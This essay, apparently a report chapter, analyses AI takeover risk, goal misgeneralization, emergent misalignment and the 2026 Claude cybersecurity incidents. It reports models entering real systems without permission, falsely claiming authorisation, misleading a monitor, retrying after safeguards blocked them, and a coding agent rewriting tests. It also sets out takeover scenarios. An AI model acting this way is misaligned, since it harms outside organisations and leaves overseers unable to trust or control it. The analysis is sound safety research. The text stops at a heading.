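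The human must also choose well. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than the 2 from acting if *e* is above 0.4. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10*e*, so an error rate of just over 5 per cent would make acting the better choice. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, and the robot thinks the action is probably good, waiting is better only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be by acting.

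Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. Uncomfortably, the same reasoning may come to apply to adults as a system's judgement improves, or as the system becomes more confident in it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

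The model also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the old system.

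If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its perfectly rational user will sometimes do best by acting without asking. Garber and colleagues also found that even giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

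Bypassing human approval is not always harmful, since the user in this example is better off as a result. The original game also shows that capability alone does not make a robot resist being switched off. A very capable robot with the right aim and enough doubt would have an incentive to let a human switch it off. Nobody has yet shown how to train a system that reliably has both the right aim and enough doubt.

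### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the worry about power-seeking AI into an argument with explicit probabilities. The argument concerns what he calls *APS systems*, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would let them do.

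Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies them together. Every premise refers to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
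| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Small changes of opinion can have this effect because the probabilities are multiplied together. For example, raising both 40 per cent figures to 60 would give nearly 12 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his original premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

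The table also gives separate figures for a trillion dollars of damage and for existential catastrophe. A trillion dollars is ten times the damage threshold for a mass catastrophe, but Carlsmith adds up the damage from many incidents, while the threshold applies to a single event. He originally thought harm on that scale was more than twice as likely as an existential catastrophe, largely because he expected people to fight back. Smaller failures would serve as warnings, and governments and companies might respond with recalls, new laws or bans.

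A system seeking power might also have to hide its activities, break into well-defended computers, obtain money and persuade people to work for it. Developing new weapons could take laboratories and factories, which are hard to conceal. Carlsmith thinks people could still lose if automated AI research improved systems faster than anyone could respond, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they were likely to succeed in resisting.

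Splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability estimate, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. They may also judge later premises without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and adds that his estimate is a lower limit, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

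His estimate covers only one route to catastrophe. Someone could accept all six probabilities and still think a false nuclear alarm is just as dangerous. The argument is therefore better support for thinking that capable, misaligned systems are a major source of existential risk than for thinking that capability is necessary for the worst outcomes.

### How much capability would be enough?

The systems Carlsmith describes only have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. They could do this without being *superintelligent*, meaning far better than people at almost everything. Bales and colleagues mention two other ways AI systems could become powerful without extraordinary individual ability. Software is easy to copy, so very many moderately capable systems could work together. People might also willingly give AI systems power, as when an army lets software control its drones.

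*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, places the threshold for catastrophe at the ability to do large-scale, original science, such as curing cancer. A system doing such work would meet obstacles that nobody could list in advance, so its makers could specify only the result they wanted. To keep pursuing that result despite the obstacles, the system would have to behave as if it had a goal. But training rewards observable behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. The system might therefore acquire a goal its makers did not choose, along with great skill at overcoming obstacles, which would include people trying to contain it.

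Recent progress allows a rough test of this argument. The 2024 report's examples of work on the relevant scale include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. No catastrophe followed, which suggests that exceptional ability in one field isn't enough to cause one. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the 2024 report is about work that needs a wide range of skills, and a mathematician does not have to run a laboratory or win over a hostile official.

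*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how independently a system acts, how many kinds of task it can do, and how well it does them. A robotic lawnmower acts independently but can only mow. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is excellent at that one task but does not act on its own. Casper and colleagues consider both easy to control, and they expect systems that score highly on all three measures to be the hardest to control.

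### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looks for gaps in the case for existential risk from AI. She reduces that case to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and systems with terrible goals will probably take control of the future.

Grace objects to the claim about pursuing goals because the word "goal" covers too much. A system that always did whatever best served its aim might well try to control everything, but one that merely tended to bring about some outcome would not necessarily do so. She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for a strange new way to do so. Customers might prefer such systems because they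 are predictable, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

The 2024 report's argument about science is a partial reply, since nobody can write out the rules for curing cancer in advance. The market has also favoured systems that act on their own. Casper and colleagues describe a sharp increase in the use of AI agents during 2025, and the agents now have more independence. But a useful agent does not have to pursue its aim regardless of the consequences, so Grace's distinction still matters.

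Grace doubts the claim about terrible goals partly because an AI system might not be a disaster if its values differed from its makers' no more than people's values differ from each other's. Machine learning is also good at copying complicated things. Image generators learned to produce convincing faces with all their features, and Grace thinks AI systems might learn human values equally well. Many systems might also have only short-term goals, which would give them little reason to take over the world.

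The comparison with faces is weak because anyone can see whether a face has a nose, but people can judge a system's goals only from its behaviour, which may be misleading. In one experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Grace accepts that a system that only pretended to share its makers' goals could have almost any goals. But she doesn't think such pretence is inevitable, and if developers can avoid it, she expects the remaining differences to be small.

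Her most persuasive objections are to the claim about taking control. Humans are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and build on one another's work. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than a person should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society. People will also have their own AI tools, and they may refuse to give untrustworthy systems money, legal rights or important jobs.

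Seizing control also takes a lot of effort and resources. Grace remarks that taking over the universe would, in principle, help her find romance, but that it is plainly not the best way to do so. Similarly, the coffee robot might benefit from resisting people, but resistance isn't worthwhile if the benefit is too small to justify the effort and resources it takes.

These points are a strong argument against a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman system, but a weaker one against a takeover by many systems. If 100,000 people can build an atomic bomb, 100,000 copies of a system as capable as those people might do something comparable, provided they had the materials. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating their work. She also notes that nobody knows how much AI labour there will be, or how much of it will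 serve the systems' own goals.

Finally, Grace objects that the whole argument applies equally well to corporations, which few people expect to end humanity. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do things no individual can. One reply is that they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Carlsmith adds that human abilities limit what corporations can do and that human values guide them. Grace answers that the argument should then include these differences explicitly. If it did, the danger would lie in abilities that do not depend on human cooperation, which would make capability even more central.

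Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no good argument that it is overwhelmingly likely. Her objections do not support the view that ordinary bugs are enough. If she is right, a system would need greater capability to take control, or would be less likely to try. Someone who accepted all her points could reasonably conclude that neither bugs nor misaligned agents are likely to end humanity.

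### Where the argument stands in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that a loss of control requires AI systems that have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against people's intentions, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. It concludes that existing systems did not pose an immediate risk. They had shown some of the relevant abilities in laboratories, but usually failed in basic ways or got caught. To escape human control, a system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world.

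That assessment quickly became dated. Some of its evidence came from tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than the models of late 2026. By July, Casper and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).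 He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without serious precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. If superintelligence is the only route to a takeover, these figures imply that a superintelligence built under those conditions would have a better than 30 per cent chance of taking over that year.

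Christiano's estimate for a single year is about as high as the lower limit Carlsmith gave in 2022 for the whole period to 2070. The main reason, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI systems are doing more and more of the research that improves AI. If this greatly speeds up progress, people will have much less time to learn from smaller failures, and both Carlsmith and Grace treat that learning as an important source of safety. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same dangers ten years earlier.

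The February assessment describes the systems that existed when it was written, while the warning is a forecast about systems that companies may soon build, so the two are consistent. Christiano's numbers are personal judgements that depend heavily on whether automated research leads to superintelligence so quickly. He is well placed to judge, and it is hard to see how his message would benefit the company whose foundation's board he sits on. But he admits that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

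*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the kind of takeover Christiano has in mind. AI agents working inside a company gain control of it and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. Every step requires systems that can plan, hide and respond to opposition, so a bug in a simple program could not produce this catastrophe. Yet Christiano told his audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". By "accident" he meant an outcome that no human intended, even though the AI systems causing it would be pursuing goals.

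## Can a misaligned goal be told apart from a bug?

Christiano's sense of "accident" covers both a blackout caused by a misplaced minus sign and a takeover by AI systems. Bugs and misaligned goals need different remedies, but either can cause the same visible mistake, and sometimes both contribute.

Picture a video game in which a character should collect a coin in each level. A program learns to play by *reinforcement learning*, which means that it tries out moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In a new level, the character misses the coin. There are at least four possible explanations:

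1. The code contains an error. A programmer typed a minus sign, so the program loses points whenever it touches a coin.
2. Someone wrote down the wrong objective. The designer awarded points for distance travelled, expecting this to lead the character to the coins.
3. The program learned the wrong goal from a correct objective. Only coins earned points, but in training every coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.
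4. The program lacks the ability. It heads for the coin but cannot jump over the obstacle in front of it.

Coding errors are the clearest example of ordinary faults and goal misgeneralization is the clearest example of a misaligned goal, but a wrongly written objective can be both. It starts as a design error, yet it can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal very well. Leveson makes a similar point that reliable software can be unsafe.

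### Wrong objectives and wrong goals

OpenAI specified the wrong objective in 2019 when it trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. People compared summaries, and the training rewarded the kind they preferred. They were told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but the instructions didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a model trained on 60,000 of these judgements copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news.

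In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. The researchers wrote that the raters' preferences "did not always match our own", and suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because that was quick to do. The software had worked correctly, and the model had learned what the training rewarded.

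In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, with 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put coins in random places, the agent generally ran past them to the end, competently avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. It had kept its skills but used them for something other than getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a failure of ability, such as dying or getting stuck, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach far worse outcomes than a clumsy one.

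Nobody could have discovered the problem by watching the agent in training. Suppose an observer thinks the agent's goal is equally likely to be the coin or the end of the level. Both goals lead to the same moves in the training levels, so the odds are still even after a million levels. Now suppose that when the coin is in the middle of a level, an agent whose goal is the end would miss it 90 per cent of the time, and an agent whose goal is the coin would miss it 5 per cent of the time. If the agent misses the coin, the odds become 18 to 1 that its goal is the end. If it misses the coin again in a second such level, they become 324 to 1.

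Langosco and colleagues use similar reasoning to define goal misgeneralization. They compare how probable the agent's behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were a *device*, meaning something that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the first probability is higher and the agent still earns little of the reward its makers intended.

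Even in this simple game, the agent's "goal" was not clear-cut. The coin still slightly influenced the agent's behaviour, and the part of the program that chose moves had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that predicted rewards. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Whether that was the wrong goal depends on whether its makers cared about colour or shape, and the training did not distinguish between them.

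Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But this fix works only if the designers know what doesn't vary in their training data, which is much harder to determine for a system that does many kinds of tasks.

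### A sign error that created a goal

The flipped sign mentioned earlier also came from OpenAI's 2019 project, and it is the best-known case of a coding error turning into something like a misaligned goal. For some tasks, the researchers trained GPT-2 to continue text in a style that people liked. The training score was a rating based on human judgements minus a penalty for straying too far from natural language. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

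That would usually have led the model to write gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The invented figures below show how two reversals could combine, assuming that one flipped the whole score and the other flipped the penalty back, so that it still counted against the model.

| Text | Rating | Penalty | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
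| Pleasant | 5 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −6 |
| Fluent but obscene | −5 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 20 | −22 | 22 | −18 |

Pleasant text has the highest intended score. Reversing the whole score makes gibberish score highest, and restoring the penalty for unnatural text makes fluent obscenity score highest instead. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt the training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line.

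The bug had created a misaligned goal, at least in the same sense that the CoinRun agent had one. The distinction between bug and goal still matters for the repair, because correcting the code fixes the next training run but doesn't change a model already trained with the faulty code.

Bad data can have a similar effect without any error in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on a *reward model*, a program that scores another model's answers during training. The researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. This inverted its preferences in seven other subjects as well. The inversion was more complete than when they trained the underlying language model on the same data. A developer who used such a reward model to train a chatbot would be rewarding harmful answers.

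### Grok's old instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler, sometimes without prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) adds that Grok threatened the Turkish president and, in a reply about the Texas floods, drew attention to a user's Jewish surname.

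xAI blamed an update to its software at about 11 pm the night before, which had brought back a set of discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. The update was live for 16 hours. Engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three of them. One encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". Together they led Grok to match hateful threads when it should have refused to join in. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system.

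On this account, the failure was partly a coding error and partly a badly written objective. It was not a lack of ability, because Grok was instructed to match the tone of the users it replied to and did so too well.

On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)). If he was right, the instructions brought out tendencies that the underlying model already had. Musk may have been writing about Grok's political slant in general, so his post doesn't refute the company's explanation, but it suggests that deleting three lines removed the trigger and left some of the cause in place.

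### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Grok's failure could at least be traced to an instruction. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a stranger failure they found by accident. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model some extra training) on 6,000 programming requests. Each came with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

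As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But its behaviour also changed in conversations unrelated to code. It told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman, and declared that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On eight questions they selected, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and they accept that such tests may not predict harm in practice.

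Their control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misbehaviour, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to imply, which is malicious when someone secretly gives a customer dangerous code but not when they write it for a class.

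Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour so broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and is associated with a certain kind of character. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

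Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how closely each of 822 prompts resembled the training examples inside the original model, and found that the closest prompts later drew the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be perfect. They calculated this from averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions about single prompts would be less accurate. Rewriting the same bad advice as code roughly halved its effect. They also took a pattern linked to misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse.

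The blocking experiment is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation would be, but the failed transfer is evidence against a single switch that works for every kind of training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) treats the question as open and lists another possible explanation, that the training process itself favours broad changes.

Researchers agree more widely that the damage can be undone. Betley and colleagues report that a smaller amount of training on harmless examples, even from an unrelated subject, notably reduces the misbehaviour, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several quick ways to realign a model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In most cases, stopping the training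 early avoided it and kept more than 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. After following one much smaller model through training, Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, so the remedy may depend on the model. Li and colleagues produced the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, so it does not strictly require a very large model.

### Is incompetence often misalignment?

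*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that the silly mistakes people sometimes cite to dismiss AI risk are often caused by the system having learned the wrong goal. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian was bareheaded, and the child was wearing one. A drone that cannot aim is much safer than one that aims perfectly at the wrong people, and improving the second drone's aim would make it more dangerous.

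The essay extends this to everyday chatbot failures. A model that invents a fact may be able to write "I don't know", and may even have some internal sign that it is unsure, but its training rewarded guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 20 per cent chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same model with the same knowledge expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points from guessing, so admitting ignorance is better. The essay gives a similar origin for flattery, since people rate answers that agree with them more highly, and for a coding agent's habit of rewriting a test to make the code pass.

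Someone who mistakes a badly directed ability for a missing one will underestimate what the system can do. One way to check is to give the system a new instruction or a little extra training. If it then produces the right answer, it probably had the ability already.

A reader commenting on the essay objects that, on this view, any departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, including ordinary buggy code. The reader argues that alignment was worth studying because of the prospect of a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile. Most of the essay's examples don't involve this kind of failure.

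The objection to the word "goal" is right. Rewarding a model for guessing explains why it invents facts, but doesn't show that it is pursuing a goal when it does. Even the drone's behaviour is ambiguous. It may have the goal of shooting people in hats, or it may have the right goal and the false belief that a hat marks a soldier. Both drones would behave identically until someone told them that the child was a civilian, and then only the one with the false belief would hold its fire. Langosco and colleagues concede that goals and abilities are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning, and a language model's early training is mostly text prediction. It seems better to keep "misaligned goal" for behaviour that a goal predicts better than a habit or a mistaken belief would, and to describe the rest as the result of a bad objective.

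### Accidents, misuse and blame

In a 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiment, objects to sorting existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted it. Krueger expects something in between, in which fairly ordinary people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He calls most of the risk *structural* and compares it to climate change.

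GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* had already argued for adding a structural perspective to those of accidents and misuse, because AI could, for example, destabilise nuclear deterrence without any system failing or anyone misusing it. Grey and Segerie also put systemic risks in a separate category, and treat accidents as making every other kind of risk worse.

Several people who replied to Krueger defended the word "accident". Engineers use it for any unplanned loss, and nobody thinks that calling the 737 MAX crashes accidents excuses Boeing. One of the people who replied also wanted a way to distinguish an AI system that does what its designers intended from one that does what they never wanted, whoever is to blame. Krueger answered that he objected more to the two-way division than to the words.

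Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. One is whether the fault in the machine is a bug or a misaligned goal, while Krueger asks why people built and released it in that condition. Explaining Grok's failures requires both questions. PolitiFact reports that two months before the Hitler posts, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked, and that in February users found that someone had manipulated its answers about misinformation to keep it from naming Musk. These were different faults, so repairing one would not have prevented the next, but they all came from the same company.

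### Four tests

A failure's origin is often hidden, and the GPT-2 case shows that even a known origin may not settle what kind of system resulted. The system's behaviour is easier to examine. A failure looks like the result of a misaligned goal if it recurs across many situations, serves an identifiable purpose, persists after a local repair and adapts when people try to correct it. It looks like an ordinary fault if it does none of these. The Therac-25 is included for comparison.

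| Case | Recurs across situations? | Serves an identifiable end? | Does a local repair remove it? | Adapts to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Only with particular timing | No | Yes | No |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Yes, reaching the end of the level | Yes, slightly more varied training | No |
| Copied summaries | Yes | Yes, high ratings | Partly | No |
| GPT-2 sign error | Yes, whatever the opening | Yes, low ratings | In the code, but not in the trained model | No |
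| Grok, July 2025 | Yes, while the instructions were live | Weakly, matching the thread | Probably, though Musk's post raises doubts | No sign of it |
| Insecure-code models | Yes, in up to half of test answers | None that is clear | Often, with brief retraining | No sign of it |

The tests give the same answer only for the Therac-25. Recurrence and purpose both suggest that the CoinRun agent and the faulty GPT-2 had goals, but a small change to the training data or the code prevented the problem. A goal in a simple system can therefore be as easy to correct as a typing mistake. The copying in the summaries was harder to fix. OpenAI reduced it to 6 per cent for Reddit posts and 30 per cent for news by starting from a model already trained on human-written summaries, but the researchers then judged only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries to be accurate. For the model that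 copied, the figures were 26 and 29.

The insecure-code models misbehave repeatedly across unrelated conversations, but praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and flawed code don't form a plan. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and not directed at a goal. If many organisations used such a model, the harm might resemble a common-cause failure, with bad advice in thousands of places at once, more than a campaign by an opponent. Recurrence alone is weak evidence of a goal, because a fixed error can also be perfectly consistent.

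People also read purpose into a machine's behaviour too easily. MCAS, the software on the 737 MAX, followed a fixed rule of lowering the nose when the sensor reading was high. That rule predicts everything MCAS did, so saying that it "wanted" the nose down and resisted the pilots' corrections adds nothing. MCAS also repeated the same action and never tried another. The CoinRun agent is different, because no rule as simple as "keep pressing right" would get it past new arrangements of enemies and obstacles.

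In a large disaster, these distinctions may make little difference to the people harmed, though none of the AI failures in the table came close to that scale. For an existential catastrophe, adaptation matters most, as the argument from correctability implies, but these cases provide less evidence on adaptation than on the other tests. The CoinRun agent could not represent the possibility of being retrained, so its failure to resist shows only that it lacked the ability. A more capable system with an equally mistaken goal might detect the retraining and behave well until it ended, which would make the repair appear to have worked.

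## When highly capable models misbehave, are they pursuing goals of their own?

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. These models were far more capable than the CoinRun agent, and some kept working around obstacles for hours. In most cases, an internet connection that should have been closed was open, so an ordinary fault also contributed. The break-ins are therefore the best evidence so far on whether bugs and misaligned goals are rival explanations or can both contribute to the same failure.

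### The Claude incidents

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models by having them retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The models run in these tests without the safeguards that keep the public versions from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, and neither company had noticed.

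Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in. It announced three incidents on 30 July 2026 and later found a fourth, from January. In three of the four, something else had gone wrong with the exercise.

| Model | Further problem with the exercise | Harm to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of a system and read one person's details | It used up its computing budget |
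| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | Copied user data in bulk and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None known | Published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | Entered one company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

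The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software probably all belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to check it. The public software library where Mythos 5 had published it removed it within an hour. None of this comes close to a large disaster, but the harm was limited partly by luck, because Mythos 5 had no control over who installed the software. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

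### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own accounts of what they believed. It now identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when that could cause harm.

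Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. In its written reasoning, the model treated 72 per cent of what it encountered as part of a simulation and clearly identified signs of the real internet only three times (about 1 per cent). When Anthropic showed the same material piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they labelled 79 per cent of it as probably real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

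Anthropic also re-ran the model from chosen points after changing what it could see. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, stronger signs of the real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. If a false belief that the target was not real had been the whole cause, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less common. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of replays.

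Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but didn't check whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked, it said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised. When asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no permission to attack a real company. In replays, a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it touched the real system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

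The research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped later, when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic notes that the model could have carried on indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked.

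Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise. It could therefore call them misaligned without concluding that they had secret aims.

Two of its findings make this less reassuring. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, but in only 13 per cent otherwise. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. This weakened oversight even if Mythos 5 did not intend to deceive anyone.

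The incidents also provide some of the evidence on adaptation that the simpler cases lacked. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions to find a way to publish its software. In replays where Anthropic's safeguards blocked it, it often tried again in slightly different ways. However, it was adapting to finish the exercise, not to protect some other aim. The testers gave it the goal of finding hidden information within the exercise, but it behaved as if finding the information was all that mattered and did not reliably observe the limits they had taken for granted.

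### The same fault at other companies

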